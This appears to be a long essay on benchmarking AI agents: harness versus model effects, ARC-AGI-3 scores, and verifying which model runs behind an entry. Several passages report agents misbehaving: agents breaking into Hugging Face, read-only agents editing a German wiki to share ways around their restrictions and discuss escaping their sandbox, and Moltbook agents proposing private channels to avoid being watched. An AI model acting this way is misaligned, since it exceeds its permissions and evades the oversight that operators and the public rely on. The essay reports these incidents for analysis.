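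Ante occasionally changes the wording and encoding of its hints but keeps the task and rules the same. Its operators claim that the size of any sudden fall in an agent's results after a change may show how much the agent had relied on memorising the old hints. They say that some of the best agents got worse immediately, that agents which apparently ignored the hints barely changed, and that average performance recovered within hours.

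This design is clever because it compares each agent with itself, so nobody needs to know which model the agent uses. But the new hints might also be harder to decode, in which case even an agent that had memorised nothing would do worse. The operators could check by giving both sets of hints to agents that had seen neither. They don't report how much performance fell or how many agents were affected, so their account supports the idea only as a hypothesis.

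The recovery is even harder to interpret. An agent might have worked out the new hints itself, or its operator might have rewritten its prompt or code. *Beyond Static Benchmarks* acknowledges this and warns against treating the recovery as a change in the model's weights (its trained parameters). Other limitations it lists include unverified model names, a self-selected group of entrants, a single narrow task and the risk that rewards encourage collusion. Disclosing these limitations makes the operators more credible, but the limitations rule out most conclusions about particular models.

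Ante's results still depend heavily on its organisers, who choose the task, write the hints, set the rewards and decide what to publish. Outsiders choose only the agents. Letting them do so answers one complaint about Kaggle Game Arena, because a developer who thinks a standard prompt puts its model at a disadvantage can write another. It doesn't help someone who thinks the task is a poor test of ability or the scoring is unfair.

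The PokéAgent Challenge shows how much those remaining choices can matter. Entry was open and 100 teams took part, but the results still depended on the organisers' rules about time. Deepest finished the speedrun in 649 actions, fewer than any other team that completed the route, and received a special award for this, but it came fifth because the organisers ranked teams by time. Heatz won with 1,608 actions, each of which took much less time. In the battling track, agents that used language models often ran short of time and either switched to simpler methods or lost. The organisers have since added a separate leaderboard with a much longer time limit.

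### What a top score proves

Open entry is most useful for finding out how well the best agent anyone can build performs. It is also useful for studying a mixed population of agents, but it is a poor way to compare models.

A top score in an open contest is useful evidence that something can be done. Heatz's run shows that an agent can reach and beat Pokémon Emerald's first gym leader in 40 minutes, even if Heatz had failed a hundred times before. It doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. Measuring that would take repeated runs of the same version.

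Low scores are much less informative. Sixteen of the 22 speedrunning teams didn't finish, but the models they used may have been able to. A weak harness, a bug or a lack of money for model calls could each stop a team from finishing.

It also matters whether the score depends on the other entrants. Heatz's time would mean the same thing if nobody else had entered, but Southampton's first place shows only that a program playing tit for tat can win with a team of helpers.

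## Separating the model's share of a result from the harness's

An agent in an open contest is a model running in a harness, and its score depends on both. For example, model A might score 60 with harness 1 and 70 with harness 2, while model B scores 50 and 75 with the same two harnesses.

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 75 |

Suppose one team enters model A with harness 1, another enters model B with harness 2, and nobody tries the other two combinations. If B scores 15 points higher on the leaderboard, readers may conclude that it is the better model.

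The model's share of that gap depends on whether the model or the harness changes first. With A in harness 1 as the starting point, changing the model first lowers the score from 60 to 50, so the model's share is −10, and changing the harness then adds 25. Changing the harness first raises the score from 60 to 70, and changing the model then adds 5. Averaging the two orders gives −2.5 for the model and +17.5 for the harness, which game theorists call their Shapley values. This is a sensible way to divide the gap, but it doesn't predict the effect of changing the model in either harness, which is −10 in harness 1 and +5 in harness 2.

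Readers of the leaderboard can't work out any of these shares, because each one depends on a score that nobody measured. B could have scored anything from 0 to 100 in harness 1, so the model's share could be anywhere from −60 to +40, even if everyone agreed to change the model first.

Real scores can mislead in the same way. Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) lists official scores for two models in two harnesses, Terminus-2 and Terminus-KIRA. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus-2 and 74.7% in Terminus-KIRA, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 68.5% and 74.8%. Gemini therefore led by 5.6 points in Terminus-2, and the two were practically level in Terminus-KIRA. But someone who saw only Opus's score in Terminus-KIRA and Gemini's in Terminus-2 would put Opus 6.2 points ahead.

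### Which combinations to run

Statisticians would describe the grid with an additive model:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + noise

The overall average is 63.75. Model A averages 65 across the two harnesses, so its effect is +1.25, and B's is −1.25. The harness effects are −8.75 for harness 1 and +8.75 for harness 2. Adding A's effect and harness 1's effect to the overall average gives 56.25, but A actually scored 60 in harness 1. The other 3.75 points are interaction, the difference between a pair's score and the sum of the overall average and its two effects. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same pair.

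Comparing models A and B in harness 1 takes two runs, and the result applies only to that harness. If there were no interaction between model and harness, switching to harness 2 would change both models' scores by the same amount, and three runs would be enough to predict the fourth score. Suppose A scores 60 in harness 1, and switching to harness 2 raises B's score by 25 points. A should then score 85 in harness 2. If it actually scores 70, the prediction is wrong, and finding that error takes the fourth run. Even four runs can't separate interaction from noise, which requires repeating at least some of the model-harness pairs.

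If models and harnesses don't interact, a larger leaderboard can separate their effects only when you can get from any entry to any other through a series of entries, changing either the model or the harness at each step. With seven models and three harnesses, this takes as few as nine runs. Estimating every interaction takes all 21 pairs, or 42 runs if each pair is run twice. An open contest may never cover the pairs needed, since each team runs only what it wants to enter.

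*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of agents on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into the same four parts. It counts retry rules and limits on answer length as part of the harness.

Self-selected entries cause a further problem, because teams tend to enter models and harnesses that work well together. According to *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Terminus-KIRA's developers tuned it for Claude Opus 4.6, and Terminus-2's developers tuned it for GPT-5.3-Codex. Such entries have more favourable interactions than random pairs would, and fitting the additive model to their results will probably credit some of the benefit of the pairing to the harness or the AI model alone. An organiser can avoid this by assigning harnesses to models at random.

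### Leaderboards and controlled grids

The strongest claims for the harness's importance come from Terminal-Bench results. *How good is your harness?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, statistically divides the variation in Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores between models and harnesses. It found that picking the best harness raised scores by about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses worked better with some models than with others. But the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck, as with the twenty equal entries described earlier, so comparing the best harness with the best model favours whichever side has more candidates.

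*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, looked at the same leaderboard, where official submissions attempt every task five times. The gaps between harnesses were much larger than the standard errors of most of the relevant entries, so chance is unlikely to explain them, though selection still might. It can also be unclear what an entry's harness contains. The top entry using Claude Opus 4.6 scored 81.8%, but *Meta-Harness* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce that figure from the team's public code.

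Some researchers have avoided these problems by running every combination of model and harness themselves. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses called Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. Each pair attempted the same 50 command-line tasks once, with a 15-minute limit per task. A model's pass rates in any two harnesses differed by 0 to 8 percentage points. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap was 0 to 18 points, and chance could easily explain the smaller gaps.

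The two models were 4 to 10 points apart in the same harness, so even these results don't show that the model mattered much more than the harness. Fifty tasks are too few to be confident about the effect of either. In four of the six combinations, the published count of solved tasks is one or two lower than the published pass rate implies. Each task is worth 2 points, so these discrepancies of 2 to 4 points are significant relative to an 8-point gap.

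The harnesses differed most clearly in cost. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text that developers charge for) per solved task as Goose, although some of this gap may reflect how each harness counts them. The harnesses also failed in different ways, whichever model they ran. Goose usually stopped when it was stuck, only OpenHands-SDK submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode ran out of time most often.

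In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested whether changing the harness affects outcomes more than repeating the same run. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single tool, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%.

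Four of the models also ran on another 447 tasks, where eight of the twelve pairwise differences between harnesses were within 5 points. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of one another in the first run. In the second, OpenCode was 3.4 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent. That run alone would have shown a significant harness effect, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points, which was not significant.

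Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. The first is Arena's test of 21 combinations, described earlier, which used the harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Pi. In the second, Milev and Kanagala (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 in six agent frameworks using *Arena*, a benchmarking tool unrelated to the leaderboard company. Frameworks that needed two to four times as much task-specific code in complex scenarios did not get more answers right.

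Large effects have appeared in several controlled comparisons as well as in self-selected leaderboard entries. The small effects so far seem to come from controlled grids.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) highlights the leaderboard's results on a small set of software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of them in SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, but only 34% in the leaderboard's generalist harness. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's fell by nearly 48 points.

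Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in each of three harnesses on 100 tasks, with two runs of each pair. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. Under the additive model, average harness effects account for about 88% of the variance among the nine scores and average model effects for about 3%, with interaction and noise making up the rest.

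*When Agents Fail* (2026) describes a test of four models in each of four harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2, with four attempts per task. MiniMax-M3 averaged 21.6% in DeepAgents and 39.6% in OpenCode, a difference of 18 points. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites another controlled study, *Claw-SWE-Bench*, in which the choice of harness shifted scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4. Liu and Han cite *Agents' Last Exam*, in which the harness mattered much less.

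| Comparison | Harnesses | Spread between harnesses, same model (points) | Spread between models, same harness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues, software bugs | One specialised, one generalist | 34 to 48 | 22 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) |
| *Claw-SWE-Bench* | Five | 27.4 | 29.4 |
| *When Agents Fail*, three of the models | Four | 3 to 18 | 9 to 24 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Three, from minimal to elaborate | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |
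| Liu and Han, 447 tasks | Three released products | 2 to 9 | 22 to 27 |
| Vats and Golev | Three released products | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| *Agents' Last Exam* | Five | 4.9 | 16.8 |

Selection probably inflates the harness effect on leaderboards, but it can't be the main reason estimates of that effect disagree, because researchers who chose the combinations of model and harness themselves have found effects ranging from 2 to 48 points.

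### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models and harnesses. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard. Their weakest harness had no retries, no checks and no way of shortening a long history, while their strongest had all of these, so the harness was almost bound to matter more than the model. Liu and Han, by contrast, used models ranging from a fairly small open-weight one to Claude Opus 5.5, and their harnesses were all finished products that people use. Whether the harness matters as much as the model can depend on which models and harnesses are compared, so a general ratio between the two wouldn't mean much.

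A harness's score also depends on how well it is connected to the benchmark. Liu and Han point out that one harness in *Claw-SWE-Bench* scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with the full one. That gap is twice the spread between the five harnesses. An organiser who connects one harness carelessly may therefore measure the quality of the connection rather than the harness.

A harness also matters more when the model runs into a limit. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) compared two configurations of one harness, using the same model and 169 software tasks. The basic configuration kept the whole history in the model's context and stopped when the history no longer fit. The other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. With a context window of 20,480 tokens, the basic configuration solved 43 tasks and the other solved 72. With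 a window of 262,144 tokens, the results were close.

Lewis built the harness and had tuned its settings partly on tasks from the same benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar work. But the same settings also helped three other models in the small window, and it makes sense that managing space helps most when space is short. Before the experiment, Lewis checked the basic configuration against mini-SWE-agent on 500 tasks, and the two agreed on 87.6% of outcomes. Liu and Han got similar agreement from repeating a run, although their tasks were harder.

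Limits also explain some interactions between model and harness. In Liu and Han's tests on the 447 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other harnesses with Qwen3.8-27B. When a response from this model reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted it to continue but OpenCode did not. OpenCode failed 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A developer who chose a harness from either result alone could easily make the wrong choice for the other model.

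Claims that models and harnesses interact also need repeated runs. Zhang and colleagues found that two models swapped places in six of nine comparisons when the harness changed. But if the models were equally good and chance alone decided their order in each harness, we would expect 4.5 reversals. Three of the six reversals also depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one attempt in 200.

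Small tests make harness effects harder to measure. Liu and Han calculate that, with 45 tasks, a 13-point difference between two harnesses would be statistically significant only about half the time. With 445 tasks, a difference of about 5 points would be significant four times in five. A small study can therefore miss a sizeable harness effect or find a large one by chance.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

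ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case because one model has two very different official scores. The benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its scoring compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people need. In September 2026, the organiser, ARC Prize, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and it compacts the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can still use it. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

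| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline figures aren't quite comparable, because each is the best result in its harness and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap ranges from about 36 to about 80 points, so the harness's effect varies with effort even for this one model on this one test. Extra reasoning mostly helped in the Standard harness, but scores in the Provider Adapter had almost no room to improve.

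Both scores measure Astra in a particular harness, so which one to use depends on the question. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can work out these games. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and it keeps and condenses what the model has already worked out, so the ideas came from the model.

Other harnesses do contain such knowledge. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", which ARC Prize describes as having as much human intelligence as possible built in. It scored 95.3% on the public games. Crediting a model with scores like these would be wrong, because people supplied much of the solution. A good check is whether the harness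 still helps on games its designers have never seen.

I would read 62.7%, the lower figure, as a measure of how well Astra performs when it loses its train of thought after every move. The people who set the human baseline didn't have that handicap. In the Standard harness the model has to decide what is worth writing down, so the score depends on note-taking as well as puzzle-solving. There is still a reasonable argument for preferring the lower figure. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games in this harness, and on that view Astra's lower score reflects a real weakness.

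Astra's 62.7% is the right figure for comparing it with other models, because they have scores from the same harness. Many people used its 99.9% instead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a widely shared comparison, which TNW itself had published, set the 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score came from the Standard harness.

These scores fit the same grid as the worked example, but Sol's score in the Provider Adapter is missing. If we change the model first, its share of the 92.1 points between the two figures is 54.9, the gap between Sol and Astra in the Standard harness. If we change the harness first, we need the missing score to calculate the model's share. OpenAI tested Sol on the public games with similar settings, and its score rose by 25 points, almost tripling. If the hidden games gave a similar improvement, Sol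 would score between 22% and 33%, and the model's share would be between 67 and 77 points. Astra is clearly the better model at these games in either order, but the popular comparison made the difference look larger than it probably is.

### Whether a common harness is fair

The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, but OpenAI argues that those conditions put its models at a disadvantage. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise long conversations. When OpenAI allowed Sol to do both, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

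OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later supported OpenAI's main point. A rule that deletes reasoning after every action applies to all models, but it lowers performance more for a model trained to rely on that reasoning. Other kinds of training can have similar effects. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records from one harness lost up to 29 points when they were moved to another.

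An alternative is to let each developer use its own features. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. He acknowledges that different settings create "a potential parity issue", but considers this acceptable if organisers clearly report the settings and the cost.

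Clear reporting alone doesn't make the scores comparable. The same article reports OpenAI's claim that Sol's 38.3% beats the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Sol's score came from the public games with OpenAI's settings, while Opus 5's was its official score. To support the claim, someone would have to run both models on the same games, preferably with each developer's recommended settings.

Even then, the result would partly reflect the quality of each developer's software. On Terminal-Bench 2, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness beat DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek's own harness by 13.5 points. But *When Agents Fail* also reports that more than a third of the runs in DeepSeek's harness ended abnormally. Some of the gap may therefore come from crashes and cut-off runs, and a comparison that lets everyone bring their own harness can't show how much.

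The advantage a model gets from its own developer's harness may also be smaller than developers suggest, at least in coding. Liu and Han tested Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes, and in two harnesses from other developers. On the 45 hardest tasks, it solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code's lead of about 2 points wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A DeepSeek model also solved about as many of the hard tasks in DeepSeek's own harness as in other harnesses.

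A common harness is therefore biased, but the bias can be anything from negligible to very large, so an organiser has to measure it. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in at least two harnesses, with everything else the same. The harnesses should differ in something that could plausibly affect the results, such as how they handle a long history. If one model wins in both harnesses by more than the variation between repeated runs, the choice of harness probably isn't responsible for its lead. If the order reverses by more than that variation, which model is better depends on the harness, and the organiser should publish both results instead of an average that hides the reversal.

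The cost of this check varies widely. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of about $1.84 per attempt, testing two models in each of two harnesses, with two attempts at each of 100 tasks, would cost about $1,500. ARC Prize's twelve Astra runs cost about $359,000 in total.

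## Knowing which model is behind an outside entry

An organiser can only test two models in two harnesses if it knows which models it has. With outside entries, it usually doesn't know, because the agent runs on the operator's own machine and sends the arena a bet, a button press or a post. The model name on the leaderboard is the one the operator reported.

Investigators can have a detailed record of an agent's actions and still not know which model it runs on. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face traced many thousands of actions and could guess what kind of harness produced them, but it wrote "used LLM still not known", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. OpenAI later said that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model.

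### How a label goes wrong

Some labels are false because an operator deliberately names an expensive model and runs a cheap one. An operator can also give a false label unknowingly, if they bought access from a reseller that supplied the wrong model. People who can't afford a developer's official service, or live where it isn't available, often use resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers, and found signs that some of them supplied a different model from the one they advertised.

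A provider can also change a model without changing its name. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists several such changes, including further training, a new system prompt and quantisation, which stores the model's parameters less precisely to save money. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tracked 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) with hourly requests for more than four months and detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. Most remain unconfirmed. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. An entrant's model could therefore change during a contest without the entrant knowing.

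Sometimes no single model name accurately describes an entry. A harness can send difficult decisions to one model and routine summaries to another, or rely mostly on conventional software, as some PokéAgent entrants did. A person may even be choosing the actions.

### Llama 4 Maverick

An accurate label can also mislead people. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. Meta announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The leaderboard entry, labeled Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, wasn't the model that people could download.

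The wording of Meta's announcement was easy to miss. Willison overlooked it and first reported in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that Maverick was in second place, then added a correction.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, with the prompts, answers and votes. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

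It isn't clear that Meta broke any rule. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Chatbot Arena didn't expressly forbid customised versions and that the entry's name included the word "Experimental". In the statement that Willison reproduces, LMArena complained that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. LMArena promised to update its policies, and a later rule requires developers to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

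That confirmation still depends on trusting the developer. LMArena could check Maverick because Meta had published the model's weights. With a closed model, LMArena could only compare answers from two services that the developer controls.

### Testing a model's identity

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) sets out a standard way to check whether a service is running the model named on its label. The auditor sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to the service and to a trusted copy of the named model, then uses a statistical test to check whether the two sets of answers plausibly come from the same distribution.

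Organizers can't identify the model behind an outside entry by checking whether its answers are identical to a known model's. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to commercial services and to their own copies of two models, with random sampling turned off. The answers never matched exactly, probably because the hardware and software differed.

The simplest version of the test uses probes that a model either passes or fails. Suppose the claimed model passes 50% of them and a likely substitute passes 60%. The organiser wants to flag an honest entry only 5% of the time (the significance level) and to catch the substitute 80% of the time (the power). The number of probes it needs is

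n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. An honest entry would pass about 97 of the 194 probes, and the organiser would flag any entry that passed at least 14 more or 14 fewer than that. This assumes the organiser already knows the claimed model's pass rate precisely. If it has to estimate that rate by collecting the same number of answers from its own copy, it needs about 390 answers each from the entry and the copy.

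The choice of probes can matter much more than this. One reseller's GPT-4o mini gave answers that resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.6% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and Qwen scored 42.9%. On a mathematics competition, GPT-4o mini scored 14.4% and Qwen 3.3%. By the same formula, detecting such a swap would take nearly 7,000 questions like GPQA's but only about 60 like the competition's.

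An operator can also make a swap harder to detect by using the substitute for only some requests. If one request in five goes to the substitute in the worked example, the pass rate rises from 50% to 52%, and the organiser needs about 4,900 probes to detect the swap. More sophisticated tests have the same weakness. Cai and colleagues measured how similar pairs of answers were within and between two sets, then shuffled the answers between the sets 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance would produce. When a quantised version of the model supplied 20% of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest provider.

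### Audits of resellers

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues audited 24 endpoints, eight models from each of three resellers. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven endpoints matched the wrong model. At two resellers, for example, the endpoint sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open-weight model.

Some of these mismatches may be mistakes. Four of the eleven endpoints matched a larger or newer model than the customer requested, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5 mini. A dishonest reseller would have little reason to make that substitution. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues treat a match as evidence, but not proof, of a model's identity.

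A correct fingerprint match doesn't guarantee normal performance. LLMmap correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly there, compared with 84% through Google's own service. The audit couldn't establish why. An organiser who relied on the fingerprint alone would have accepted the label and badly underestimated the model.

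The researchers also tried LLMmap on six endpoints whose models they knew. It wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. Suppose an arena has 1,000 entries, of which 100 are mislabelled. At those error rates, the test would catch 95 mislabelled entries but also flag 27 honest ones, so about 22% of the flagged entries would be honest. A flag is therefore a good reason to investigate an entry, but isn't enough to justify disqualifying it.

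### Why these tests are weaker in an arena

In the reseller audits, researchers sent questions straight to a model and read its answers. In an open contest, the harness sits between the organiser and the model. It may add instructions to the question, look up the answer with a tool, or return only the final action, such as "fold", which reveals far less about the model than a paragraph of text does.

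A harness can also make an honest entry look false. If an operator's prompt raises the claimed model's pass rate from 50% to 60%, the entry will score the same as the substitute in the worked example, and the test will flag it 80% of the time. To avoid this, the organiser would have to run its own copy of the model in the operator's harness, which the operator may not want to share.

Providers that serve the right model may still run it with different settings, such as different default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that tries to allow for this by measuring how unlikely the claimed model would be to produce each answer. A change of settings tends to shift the scores of all the answers together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that remain unlikely under any settings. The approach is sensible, but it requires the claimed model's probabilities, which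 the developers of closed models often don't provide.

An uncooperative operator can defeat a good test. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely audit questions, sends them to the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. An entrant could do the same by checking whether a message looks like part of the game. The organiser can disguise its probes as ordinary play, but then the only answers it gets are ordinary moves.

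Comparing an entry with its own earlier behaviour, as Ante does, can reveal a change but can't identify the model.

Asking the agent for its name is even less reliable. When Cai and colleagues put "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" in the system prompts of three other companies' models, the models' answers generally matched the prompt, though some occasionally contradicted it. Without such a prompt, models often gave the right family and developer but couldn't reliably state their size or whether they were quantised.

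### The agents that called themselves OpenAI's

In September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published a report on about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on DSEwiki, a largely abandoned German wiki for programmers. In *Import AI 472*, Clark quotes the report's description of the agents as "self-identifying as from OpenAI". The agents were supposed to look things up online without writing anything, but they found a way to edit the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

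The names were weak evidence by themselves, because anyone could edit the wiki and call themselves "OpenAIResearcher". The posts appeared under more than 3,700 names, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that roughly half the accounts used names that referred to OpenAI. However, one operator could have generated all of these names.

Evidence that agents belong to a particular company is stronger when it would be unlikely if they belonged to someone else. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that about 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft Azure addresses. OpenAI uses Azure, but so do many other companies, so this is only weak evidence that the agents were OpenAI's. The timing is more persuasive because visitors from OpenAI's own network in San Francisco first appeared on the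 wiki on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. A moderator had been deleting pages since earlier that month without stopping the agents, so someone at OpenAI most likely stopped them.

The researchers still had to make an educated guess about whose agents they were, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesperson at first would not say whether the agents were the company's. The day after the report came out, OpenAI posted a statement acknowledging that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full. Companies rarely claim embarrassing incidents that aren't theirs, so the statement more or less settles who ran the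 agents.

The statement doesn't specify which model or harness wrote the posts, or whether there was more than one of either. If DSEwiki had been an arena, its leaderboard could have listed the entrant only as "an OpenAI agent".

Investigators later linked more than ten other sites to the same activity. According to Reuters, many investigators matched strings of text or usernames from the wiki with those on other sites from around the same time, though Reuters couldn't verify every claim. Such a match suggests that two sets of posts share a source but doesn't identify it. The evidence is much stronger if the posts predate the report, because anyone could have copied the strings afterwards.

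The agents' names correctly identified the company, but there was no obvious reason to falsify them. An entrant who wants to win a prize or make a rival's model look bad may well have a reason to lie about which model is behind the entry.

### Finding out what ran

An organiser who needs to know the model can call it itself, run the submitted code or ask for proof of what ran.

| Remedy | What the organiser can establish | What can still go wrong |
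|---|---|---|
| Call the model itself | Which provider and model name answered each request | The provider may change the model or supply a special version |
| Run the submitted code | What software the entry contains and what it calls | Requests to a closed model still go to an outside service |
| Require signed or hardware-backed proof | Which model, or which code and weights, produced an answer | The agent may ignore the answer |

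The organiser can make the model calls, using entrants' prompts and tools and buying access directly from the developer rather than through a reseller. This prevents operators from mislabelling the model. The organiser also gets a record of every request, so it can see whether an agent used several models. But it has to pay for the calls, and entrants lose some freedom over how their agents run.

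An organiser that runs the submitted code, as dev.fun does in Poker Arena's sandbox, can also see how much of the work conventional software does. If the model is open-weight, the organiser can come close to confirming which model it is by loading the weights itself and comparing the file's hash, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, with the hash of the developer's published file.

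Entrants who won't hand over their code could instead provide proof of which model they used. A provider could sign a receipt that lists the model, the request and the answer, which would stop an entrant from inventing any of them. The organiser would still have to trust the provider. An organiser with its own copy of the model could also rerun some recorded requests with the same random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes checks that use a shared seed from tests that only compare distributions.

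Hardware can reduce the need to trust the provider. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that the machine's owner can't secretly alter. The hardware can sign a statement of which code and weights it has loaded, and the organiser can check this against published hashes. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way and found that it processed about 3% less text when handling 64 requests at once, and 15% less with a single request. The slowdown seems manageable, at least for a small model on one chip. The larger obstacles are that providers have to agree to offer such proof and the organiser has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

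Even perfect proof that a model produced an answer doesn't show that the agent used it. An entrant could pay for a signed answer from a model, discard it and play a move chosen by a poker program. To rule this out, the organiser also has to see how the harness turns answers into actions, which usually means the organiser has to run the harness.

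## Hidden human operators in the Moltbook data

An organiser who knows which model wrote a post may still not know whether a person told it what to write. This problem affects nearly all research on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Within days of the site's launch, agents seemed to be founding a religion and turning against humanity, and researchers still disagree about how much of this came from the agents' owners.

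### What people saw and what Wiz found

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, says he had an AI assistant write all the code. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a person gives their agent a sign-up link and the agent registers itself. Agents can post, comment and vote, while people are only supposed to watch. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness for personal assistants.

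Screenshots soon spread showing agents discussing their own consciousness, preaching a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and suggesting a move to private channels because people were watching. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed at first, but shortly afterwards called the site "a dumpster fire".

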